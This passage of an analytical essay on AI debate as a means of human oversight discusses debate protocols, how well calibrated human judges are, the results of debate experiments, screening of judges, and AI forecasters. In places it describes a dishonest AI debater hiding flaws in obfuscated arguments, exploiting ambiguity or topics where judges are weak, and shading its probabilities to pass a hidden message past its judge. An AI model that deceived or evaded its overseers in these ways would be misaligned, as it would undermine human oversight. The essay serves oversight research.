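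If K is 1, then d is 150, the tolerance is 1/600 (about 0.17 percentage points) and r is about 20 million. A conclusion that needs five independent subclaims, each with a 90% chance of a yes, has a K of about 4.1, so checking one disputed probability in that debate would take about 330 million answers.

The constants behind these figures were chosen to make a proof work, so the figures don't estimate how much human effort a real debate would need. The proof needs the share of yes answers in the sample to be within 1/(8d) of the true share at least 98% of the time. It uses a general formula that puts an upper limit of 2e^(−s²r/3) on the chance of an error of s or more. With s = 1/1200 and r = 20 million, that limit is 2%. The ordinary normal approximation gives the same assurance with about 2 million answers. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants again, and Brown-Cohen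 and colleagues advise readers to trust those if in doubt. The number of answers grows with the square of K, so in practice delicate arguments need far more human effort than robust ones.

No human in this protocol has to be calibrated. The prover's 75% is a forecast of what people will say, not the chance that the study is flawed. If three-quarters of people would wrongly call a sound study flawed, 75% is the winning answer. So people's yes-or-no answers must be right often enough to lead to the right conclusion. They must also be independent, which means asking many different people, because someone asked the same question again will probably repeat their first answer.

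A single judge who could state the share of yes answers directly would save a great deal of work, but they would have to be calibrated to within 1/600, far closer than anyone is known to be. Even the trained teams in the Good Judgment Project had an average overconfidence score of 0.007, about four times that tolerance. It would also be very hard to show that a judge was good enough, because measuring how often they are right when they say 75%, with a standard error of 1/600, would take about 67,500 claims.

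*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) showed that this tolerance also lets a prover alter its probabilities slightly and still win. Over many steps, the pattern of these changes can convey information about something that isn't in dispute, so a judge could reach the right verdict and still pick up a message that the debate was not meant to carry.

### Letting an AI system estimate the probabilities

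Doubly-efficient debate requires the prover to write out its whole argument. In a recursive debate, the prover splits its claim into subclaims and expands only the one in dispute, which is much less work. But a dishonest prover can hide a flaw where neither debater can find it. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that a factor exists, but finding it could take longer than either has. The honest debater therefore knows the argument is wrong but can't say which subclaim is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

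*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by letting the second debater, the estimator, express doubt without locating the flaw. The estimator gives a probability for each of the prover's subclaims. The prover then has to choose a subclaim and say whether its estimate is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If one false subclaim is hidden among 100 and neither debater can find it, the estimator can give each a 99% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is wrong by only one percentage point, so it gains almost nothing from having hidden the flaw.

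The human's only task is to answer one yes-or-no question in the last round. Suppose the estimator has given the last subclaim a probability of 90% and the prover says that is too high. The prover gains 0.9 if the human answers no and loses 0.1 if the human answers yes, so it gains on average only if the estimate was too high.

The theory treats the human's answer as correct. The stakes rise in each round by a factor that depends on how sensitive the argument is. If that factor is 4 and there are three levels of subclaims, the protocol guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of only 1/256, while a single wrong answer from the human can change the payoff by 1. If people make mistakes, the estimator will have to learn to predict the mistakes as well as the truth.

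The protocol's guarantee for honest provers covers only stable arguments, in which small errors about the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a δ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × δ chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. A true conclusion will lose if the prover can find only unstable arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

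The difference between the two kinds of probability matters when judges rate subclaims. Suppose a conclusion needs five subclaims to be true, and exactly one is false, but nobody knows which. A perfectly calibrated judge would give each subclaim 80%. Multiplying these gives the conclusion a 33% chance, when its real chance is zero. Even a well-calibrated human who rated the subclaims one at a time could not avoid this mistake, but the estimator can, because it gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.

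### Ruling out fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol that makes sensitivity to errors part of the debate. The prover again splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic can then pick a subclaim to debate further or show that the conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, in which case the prover loses at once.

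Their main example is a claim that holds if most of the papers in a field support it. Suppose the prover says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half the papers support it, so the prover has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. A critic who doesn't know which papers were miscounted can pick one of the supposed supporters at random and have at least a (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4, chance of finding a miscounted one.

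Now suppose the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. A single error would overturn the majority, so the critic might have to check all 50. Under the protocol, this argument is too sensitive, so the prover loses. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable because nobody should trust a conclusion that depends on every one of many fuzzy human judgments being correct.

The sensitivity in the first case is 4, the inverse of the critic's chance of finding an error. If a conclusion depends on all n of its subclaims being true, its sensitivity is n, so arguments with many necessary steps do badly.

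If the sensitivity is at most ρ at each of d levels, one debate has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a false claim. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/64, and about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching the prover. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking every final subclaim would take almost a million answers. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking questions can do much better than this debate protocol.

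The human again answers yes or no about one subclaim at the end of each debate, and the theory assumes that the answers are always right. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of true subclaims, an honest prover has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 190 debates. An organiser could allow a few losses, but a dishonest prover might lose only about 1.6% of debates even with a perfect judge. To tell the two provers apart, the organiser would need a judge whose error rate is well below 1.6%, or would need to know that error rate very precisely.

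### Judges who are wrong about some questions

Asking more people averages out random mistakes but not mistakes that most people share. In 2025, debate theorists proposed a weaker assumption than a perfect judge, namely that the judge is wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones. A protocol can allow for this by letting the critic overrule the judge on up to that fraction of questions. The prover then wins only if its argument would survive any set of mistakes of that size. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is less clear what happens with realistic ones. The assumption concerns the judge's accuracy, not calibration.

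The fraction ε means little until someone specifies which questions it covers. If a judge is wrong about 1% of the questions that people ordinarily face, trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that almost never come up, and the judge could be wrong about nearly all of those without exceeding the 1% limit. Alternatively, ε could cover the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. Developers can find out what these are by running debates, but they would still be assuming that the judge gets nearly all of them right.

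A very broad range of questions is also a problem because the ones that matter to one debate may make up far less than ε of the total. The critic could then overrule the judge on every one of them, and almost any argument that relied on human judgment would fail.

A more basic objection is that nobody can measure ε without known answers, and debate is meant for questions that don't have them. The theorists first reply that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, which developers can compare with the judge's. This would be a practical test of judges, although it would miss any error the expert team shared. The theorists also suggest that developers could raise ε until debate stopped producing useful work, then lower it a little. That would show how much error the system can allow for and still be useful, but not how often judges are wrong. The theorists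 themselves don't consider it a very good solution.

### Accuracy and calibration in debate experiments

Experiments with human judges have mostly used simpler debates than these protocols describe. The judge reads the whole exchange and chooses between two answers, instead of ruling on one small subclaim. The experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time.

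Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) reported the first clear success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Nineteen people, most of them student debaters at New York University, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters argued over hard questions about science-fiction stories that only they could read. They could show the judge short quotations that the website marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue the debate.

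Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the two rates did not differ significantly (78% for debates and 80% for consultancies), mainly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers and at finding useful quotations.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. For each argument, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 drafts and another model chose the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and answers. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference. These debaters were far weaker than current AI systems, and an AI system might know more than its judge in ways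 other than having access to a story.

The judges in both experiments had no strong opinions about the stories beforehand. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested a harder case, true-or-false claims about COVID-19. From 650 candidates they selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics as judges. Overall accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after debates and fell from 61% to 60% after consultancies. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 percentage points, but consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63% to 56%.

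| Study | Debaters | Right after debate | Right after consultancy | Calibration after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Humans | 84% | 74% | Overconfident above 90%, mostly underconfident below |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% | Underconfident |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% | Overconfident, especially above 80% |

All three studies found that judges were both more accurate and better calibrated after debates than after consultancies. But the table looks a lot like the hard-easy effect. Judges were underconfident in the study where they were right most often and overconfident in the one where they were right least often. (Khan and colleagues also capped ratings at 95%, which limits overconfidence.)

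The worst errors came at high confidence, as in the forecasting tournament. When the judges in Michael and colleagues' debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. Across all final judgments, their confidence differed from the share they got right by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 17 points in consultancies. With 154 debates, some of that gap is due to chance.

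The judges' overconfidence lowered their scores. The study scored each judge by log₂ of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 each time they prolonged the debate. Someone who says 50% scores −1, and confident mistakes score far worse. The judges averaged −0.89, or roughly −0.8 without the penalty for length. Their confidence was supposed to show which of their answers to trust, but they would have scored better, averaging −0.63, if they had picked the same answers and said 84% every time.

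The COVID-19 results have the same pattern. Rahman and colleagues' judges had a Brier score of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, apparently on the 0 to 1 scale. Someone who was right 70% of the time and always said 70% would have scored 0.21. The 0 to 100 rating scale may be part of the problem. Some people said they were less than 40% sure of their answer to a true-or-false question, so they can't have treated the rating as a probability. Rahman and colleagues called the difference in Brier scores an improvement in calibration, but it also reflects the judges' greater accuracy after debates.

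Confidence was more useful in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. In debates where judges could not ask questions, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. This is evidence that their confidence helped distinguish right judgments from wrong ones, even though they were underconfident overall.

### How much judges differ

If some people are much better judges than others, results should vary widely between judges in the same experiment. Michael and colleagues' judges varied somewhat. The best two judged 36 debates between them and were right every time, and the top half were each right at least 90% of the time. But if those two judged 18 debates each, a judge of average skill would have about a 4% chance of getting them all right. With up to 19 judges, luck alone could easily produce a perfect record.

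Khan and colleagues found that judges' accuracy and Brier scores varied less in debates than in consultancies. Most of the variation came from consultancies with a dishonest adviser, where some judges recognized the dishonesty much more often than others. Each of the 21 judges handled about 23 debates, so even if all had been equally skilled, their accuracy would have varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

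Khan and colleagues chose these 21 judges from 30 people they had trained, keeping those who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. They deliberately avoided using known answers to make the selection, so this is a small example of the kind of filter that Irving and Askell wanted for finding superjudges. Unselected people might not reach 88%. Combining several judges' answers, each weighted by the judge's confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

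Many mistakes had little to do with the judge. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that judges got wrong and found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them, while the judge had overlooked or misread something in 25%. Judges were more often at fault in the earlier study by Michael and colleagues. They missed a clear argument in 38% of the wrongly decided debates, followed a false intuition in 29%, and stopped after a single round in 25%. Some debates could have more than one of these faults. Requiring at least two rounds would keep judges from stopping after one, with no need to find better judges.

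### Trusting the AI system too much

Judges in debate experiments usually don't know which answer the AI system would have given by default. In practice they often will, and they may assume it is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied this with 106 freelancers and 48 questions each on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers first gave a probability for each of two answers. They then saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that it was usually but not always right, and gave new probabilities. After about 20 minutes of researching the question online, they gave probabilities a third time.

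After this research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. The research had some value, because they moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. But they ended up right about 74% of the time, and they would have done as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4, which did not help.

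The main experiment did not involve debate, and its results cover confidence and the share of right answers, not calibration. In a pilot with 192 people, everyone could chat with the AI system, GPT-3.5, and half also read an AI-written argument for each answer, which amounts to a one-turn debate. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, the others 69%, and the AI system alone 75%. Longer debates might do better, but Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any such method had done better than by simply consulting a leading AI system that chose its own answer. Consultancy is much easier to beat because the adviser is wrong half the time.

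Deference to the AI system also makes good judges hard to identify. In the main experiment, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was between 4 and 6 percentage points. Each person answered 48 questions, so luck alone could produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. If nearly everyone accepts the system's answer, nearly everyone gets the same score, so a test to identify good judges would need many questions that the system gets wrong.

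### What the experiments recorded about the judges

None of these four studies appears to have tested whether judges with greater numeracy, actively open-minded thinking or reasoning ability did better. Michael and colleagues recruited mainly for debating experience, and Khan and colleagues selected on agreement and explanations. Rahman and colleagues selected on beliefs about COVID-19 and also recorded political views and familiarity with AI. Recchia and colleagues asked about fluency in English and experience in medicine, law and constructed languages. None of these clearly predicted the probabilities people gave to the right answers in the main analysis.

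An experiment on whether these traits predict judging skill would be fairly cheap apart from the debates, because the tests of those traits are short. With 21 judges, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a correlation between a trait and judging skill would have to be above about 0.43 to be statistically significant. Few traits have predicted forecasting accuracy that well, so a useful study would need several times as many judges, and each would have to judge enough debates to give a reliable score.

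## Whether screening could produce a good enough pool of judges

Screening could probably find judges who are better calibrated than average. The improvement in each judge would be modest, though, and screening would do little about mistakes that good judges have in common. The argument for it depends on five premises:

1. Differences in calibration between people last long enough to be useful.
2. A test can identify well-calibrated people before anyone knows the truth about the claims they will judge.
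3. Their advantage carries over to subclaims in an argument that someone has written to persuade them.
4. The error that remains is small enough for the debate protocol to tolerate.
5. That error is not concentrated on questions towards which debaters can steer the debate.

There is fairly good evidence that well-calibrated people stay that way for a while and that tests can identify them. Nobody has tested whether they stay well calibrated when someone tries to persuade them, and the evidence on shared mistakes is discouraging.

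### How much selection can gain

Suppose an organiser ranks applicants by a test score that has a correlation of r with later performance. If the relationship is linear, people who score z standard deviations above the mean on the test will on average perform r × z standard deviations above the mean. Averaging over everyone admitted gives:

expected advantage = r × i

Here i is the mean standard score of those admitted. If scores are normally distributed, i is 1.40 for the top 20% of applicants, 1.76 for the top 10% and 2.42 for the top 2%. Stricter screening has diminishing returns. Admitting the top 2% instead of the top 10% takes five times as many applicants but increases the advantage by only 38%.

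Among the volunteers in the 2018–19 forecasting tournament, traits and demographics explained 14% of the variation in accuracy, and adding a record on 80 questions raised this to 57%. The correlation r is the square root of the share explained, so it is 0.37 without the record and 0.75 with it. Admitting the top 10% would give an advantage in accuracy of about 0.66 standard deviations in the first case and 1.33 in the second.

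Both figures are optimistic because they come from the same data the researchers used to fit the models, and the models captured some chance patterns in that data. The correlations were lower when the researchers predicted accuracy on new questions.

| Basis of selection | Season 1: r | Season 1: advantage of the top 10% | Season 2: r | Season 2: advantage of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits only | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
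| Record only (item-response model) | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

The season 1 forecasters were also volunteers, so they were already a selected group. People who apply for a demanding job may be even more alike. If they are, r will usually be lower, and each standard deviation will represent a smaller difference in skill.

These gains are all in accuracy. For calibration, the Good Judgment Project data suggest an advantage of about 1.2 standard deviations at best, and only if the organiser chooses people by their past calibration.

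Even 1.2 standard deviations may be small in percentage points. Without the part due to luck, the standard deviation of people's overconfidence scores in the same project was roughly 0.11 in untrained teams and 0.04 in trained ones. The typical member of a trained team was only three or four percentage points from a perfect overconfidence score, so even a flawless screening test could gain no more than that. Training everyone for an hour might achieve more than screening.

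### Testing people before the truth is known

A test on settled claims gives quick results, but it has to be long. Suppose two people are each right about 70% of claims, but one is 70% confident on average and the other 80%. The organiser admits anyone with an overconfidence score below 0.05. On a 100-claim test, the overconfident person has about a 14% chance of passing, and the well-calibrated person has the same chance of failing. With 400 claims, both chances fall to about 1.5%.

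Screening results also go out of date, because forecasters' rankings are much less stable between seasons than within one. If the organiser admitted the top 10% of forecasters by past accuracy, their advantage would shrink from about 1.3 standard deviations to 0.7 by the next season. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly calibration fades over a year or more, so judges would need regular retesting.

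### Whether the advantage survives persuasion

A judge who gives sensible probabilities when left alone may not do so when a skilled debater is choosing what they see.

Calibration may not protect judges against some of the tricks that debaters have used. AISI cites human experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws. If a subclaim has two meanings and only one is true, a well-calibrated judge might reasonably give the true meaning 90%, and the debater could then build on the false one.

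Irving and Askell describe another kind of failure in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. In their informal debate about theoretical computer science, even a layperson who was present throughout believed the lying debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't notice, so never corrected the mistake. They let a judge ask questions during their second debate. This was a better remedy than looking for a better-calibrated judge, who could have misunderstood the question just as easily.

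Skill at one kind of probability question may not carry over to another, even without an opponent. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. People may not share this weakness, but it would matter if they did, because many subclaims in a debate are conditional. A judge might have to say how likely a drug is to work if one of its three trials turns out to be flawed.

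A good record is also little help in deciding whom to believe on questions that nobody can check yet, which are the kind debate is meant for. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that people's accuracy on short-term questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. The more accurate forecasters may still be better at judging those risks, but nobody can tell without knowing the right answers.

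### Errors that the whole pool shares

Suppose a judge's error on a subclaim has a shared part, b, which pushes every judge in the same direction, and an independent part with a standard deviation of s. If an organiser averages the probabilities of n judges, the typical error (the root mean square) is:

√(b² + s²/n)

The next table uses invented inputs. Ordinary judges have a shared error of 5 percentage points and an independent error of 15. Screening reduces the independent error to 10. In the last column, it also selects people who think alike, which doubles the shared error to 10.

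| Number of judges | Ordinary judges | Screened judges | Screened judges who think alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 10.0 |

Screening helps most with a single judge. With 100 judges it makes almost no difference, because averaging already removes nearly all of the independent error. If the screened judges think alike, 100 of them do worse than ten ordinary people. With ten judges, an increase in shared error from 5 points to just over 6 is enough to cancel the benefit of screening.

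Multiplying the judges' probabilities for several subclaims compounds their shared error, and hiring more judges of the same kind would not reduce it. A protocol with a tolerance as tight as the 1/600 in doubly-efficient debate could not use these judges' stated probabilities.

Better ways of combining judgments can help somewhat. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that methods more complex than averaging, such as prediction markets, reduce bias as well as noise and make better use of what different forecasters know. Selection can reduce bias too, but it can't remove a bias that every applicant shares. Slides from the business school INSEAD (2023) report that training in the Good Judgment Project reduced almost only noise, whereas teamwork and the selection of top forecasters also affected bias and information.

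Superforecasters, a screened group, shared an error when they forecast AI progress. On four questions about AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for experts in the field. For a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts gave 8.6%. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation across all the resolved questions, but when nearly everyone's forecast is too low, the median will be too low as well.

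Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. On this subject, choosing people for their forecasting record seems to have worked little or no better than asking the public. Alexander adds that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, but AI then solved one.

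A pool can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on the topics that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

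Debaters could exploit topics on which judges are overconfident. Suppose judges are perfectly calibrated on 95% of topics and overconfident by 25 percentage points on the other 5%. On a test that samples all topics evenly, their overconfidence score would be only about 0.01, and they would pass easily. If debaters learned to bring half of all disputes to the weak topics, the score in real debates would be about 0.125. To find such weaknesses, an organiser would have to test judges on claims that debaters had chosen.

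### Similar minds and unfair tests

It is unclear whether screening increases shared error. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the public did too, so selection may not have caused the mistake. More likely, a test of general forecasting skill didn't select for knowledge of AI.

Teams of AI forecasters provide better evidence that both diversity and quality matter. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus, reports that two developers included particular models in their systems because they tended to make different errors from the rest. But variety doesn't make up for poor quality. In summer 2026, a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots, almost matched a team of human professionals, with a score of −0.26, where 0 is a tie. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

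An organiser could use tests to exclude poor judges, then choose people with different backgrounds and expertise from the rest. This would suit the available cognitive tests, which are better at finding weak forecasters than outstanding ones.

Irving and Askell worried that a filter could bias the choice of judges, and the selection formula also gives an idea of how large that bias could be. Actively open-minded thinking correlates at about 0.35 with political liberalism, so the top 10% of scorers on a questionnaire measuring it would be about 0.35 × 1.76, or 0.6, standard deviations more liberal than the average applicant. They would also be about 0.7 standard deviations less religious, or about 0.35 if the questionnaire avoided the word "belief".

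Ability tests raise a similar concern, and a strict cut-off makes it worse. Suppose two equally large groups of applicants would judge equally well, but one averages 0.3 standard deviations lower on the test because fewer of its members are fluent in the test's language. That group would supply about 37% of the judges if the organiser admitted the top 10% of applicants, and about a third if only the top 2% got in. But a difference in average scores may also reflect a real difference in the skill, so it doesn't prove that a test is biased. To test for bias, the organiser would have to check whether people with the same score later judge equally well, whichever group they belong to. Nobody seems to have done this check for calibration.

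Interviews would not avoid the problem. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to employers who had advertised jobs, each with a randomly assigned white-sounding or African American-sounding name. The name alone significantly changed the chance of a reply. An organiser who chose judges by reading their explanations could introduce a similar bias, though hiding applicants' names would help.

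### Cheating, fatigue and cost

Tests with right answers are harder to fake than questionnaires, but anyone who takes such a test at home can ask an AI system for the answers. A forecasting record can also be faked, now that AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. Someone could pass for a superforecaster by submitting an AI system's forecasts as their own.

Copying a prediction market would also work quite well. In 2025 the best AI model on ForecastBench was GPT-4.5, and its forecasts on market questions correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). One remedy is to show everyone the market price and give credit only for improving on it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recommends this kind of comparison for AI systems, and it would suit people too. Candidates could still use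 a good AI forecaster, however, so at least the final round of testing should be supervised.

Judges might reasonably reply that they should have AI assistants in the test because they will have them at work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study of 991 people whose forecasts became 24% to 28% more accurate with help from a GPT-4 Turbo assistant. Testing people with an approved assistant would be realistic, but it would also reward them for trusting the assistant whenever it was right. If all the judges used the same assistant, they would share its mistakes.

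A single test can't show how someone will perform after months of dull work. AISI raises this problem for people who audit AI systems, because it is hard to stay attentive enough to catch a rare failure when nearly everything they see is fine. To check for this, an organiser could mix settled claims into a judge's ordinary work. If a judge rated 50 subclaims a day and one in ten was a hidden test, the organiser would have 100 results within 20 working days. These would reveal fatigue and slower drift, as long as judges couldn't tell the test items from real ones.

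Cost is a fairly weak objection to screening, because testing applicants would take far fewer hours than the judging itself. To find 1,000 judges in the top 10%, an organiser would have to test 10,000 people, which takes 10,000 hours if the test lasts an hour. If each judge then worked 500 hours a year, screening would add only 2% to the hours worked in the first year. If only the top 2% qualified, the organiser would have to test 50,000 people, and screening would add 10%. Finding that many willing applicants might be harder than paying for their tests.

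Giving less weight to less calibrated judges, an option AISI raised, can work better than excluding them. Suppose two judges make independent errors, typically 10 percentage points for one and 20 for the other. A plain average of their answers has a typical error of 11.2 points, which is worse than using the first judge alone. Giving the second judge a fifth of the weight reduces the error to 8.9 points. AISI also asks about giving less weight to answers that a judge was less sure of. This is riskier, because judges in debate experiments were often most overconfident when they were nearly certain.

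Another option is to correct people's probabilities. Platt scaling, a standard method for AI forecasters, converts each probability into log odds, multiplies them by one constant, adds a second, and converts the result back into a probability. If the first constant is 0.5 and the second is 0, 90% becomes 75%. Metaculus found that this method improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 (apparently on the 0 to 1 scale), which suggests that the bots had been miscalibrated. It could also help an overconfident judge if the judge's bias was stable.

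### AI forecasters compared with expert humans

Searching for exceptional human judges may be pointless if AI systems give probabilities as good as those of the best people. In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, where Bastani and colleagues reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model (0 to 1 scale). By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

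Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and did little updating. The Forecasting Research Institute had acknowledged that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

Dominus found a different weakness in the scores on market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due, though that price was ten days newer than the one forecasters had seen. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close to clearly beating it, and the superforecasters' result rests on 57 questions. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price unchanged would have scored about 71.

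Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by asking a team of its best forecasters, called Pros, to answer some of the same new questions as the bots. The table shows how the team of best bots scored against the Pros. Negative scores mean the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
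| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened divided by the Pros' probability. A score of −20 therefore means that the bots gave the outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. By the summer of 2026 the difference was negligible (p = 0.935), although Wilson noted that four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, bots held first place and five of the top ten places on August 20, as de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported. (He works with an AI forecasting company.)

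AI systems have caught up with expert humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The comparisons that show this all measure accuracy, so they don't show whether AI systems are equally well calibrated. But AI forecasters are much easier to test for calibration than people, because they can answer thousands of questions in a day. They are also much cheaper. Alexander says hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

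The main argument for keeping human judges is that debate is supposed to let people check AI systems. An AI judge might share the debaters' blind spots, especially if developers had trained it on similar data, and a thousand copies of one model would make nearly all the same errors. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have, so replacing people would not remove that bias. In doubly-efficient debate, the AI system's probabilities have to match human answers, so an AI judge could predict those answers but not replace them.

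As with people, an AI system's accuracy on forecasting questions also doesn't show that it would resist a deceptive argument. The subclaims in a debate have no market price for it to copy. However, AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's other questions, which are drawn from economic and other data and have no market price either, so they can do more than copy prices.

Human judges are therefore worth keeping much more for their independence and their authority over what counts as a right answer than for their forecasting skill. This weakens the case for searching for superforecasters, since AI systems can already supply that skill. AI systems could sensibly give most of the probabilities, while a smaller group of people checks a random sample of subclaims. An organiser would screen these people for resistance to misleading arguments, if a test could measure it.

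### An experiment on calibration under persuasion

Researchers could find out whether calibration survives persuasion with an experiment along these lines:

1. About 200 people take tests of numeracy, actively open-minded thinking, matrix reasoning and consistency among related probabilities. They also put probabilities on several hundred settled claims.
2. Each person later rates 200 new subclaims whose truth the researchers know. Half of the subclaims are false, and all of them are plausible to someone who doesn't know the subject.
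3. For a randomly chosen half of the subclaims, the person sees only a short neutral summary of the evidence. For the other half, they read a debate between an honest debater and a skilled one who argues for the wrong answer.
4. The researchers measure calibration and discrimination separately in each condition, and check how well the earlier tests predicted them.

The deceptive debaters would have to practise against people who had passed the screening. Irving and Askell point out that without practised debaters, the honest ones may win only because nobody has yet learned to lie well. They also recommend giving judges finished transcripts, so that hesitation or tone of voice doesn't give the liar away. When they wrote in 2019, people had to play the debaters because AI systems couldn't argue well enough, but AI systems could do it now.

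With 200 people, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between a trait and calibration. Showing that the correlation was lower under deception than without it would take more people, unless the drop was large. At five minutes per subclaim, each person would spend about 17 hours on the ratings, and the whole group would spend roughly 3,300 hours.

If calibration on the settled claims correlated at 0.5 with calibration in the deceptive debates, the top 10% on the settled claims would be about 0.9 standard deviations better calibrated in the debates than the average person screened. If the correlation was only 0.1, the advantage would be less than 0.2 standard deviations, and screening would hardly be worth doing. The researchers should also average the best-calibrated people's probabilities for each subclaim and check whether the same deceptive arguments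 fooled most of them. A further condition in which debaters choose which subclaims to dispute would show whether they can find the topics on which a screened pool is weak.
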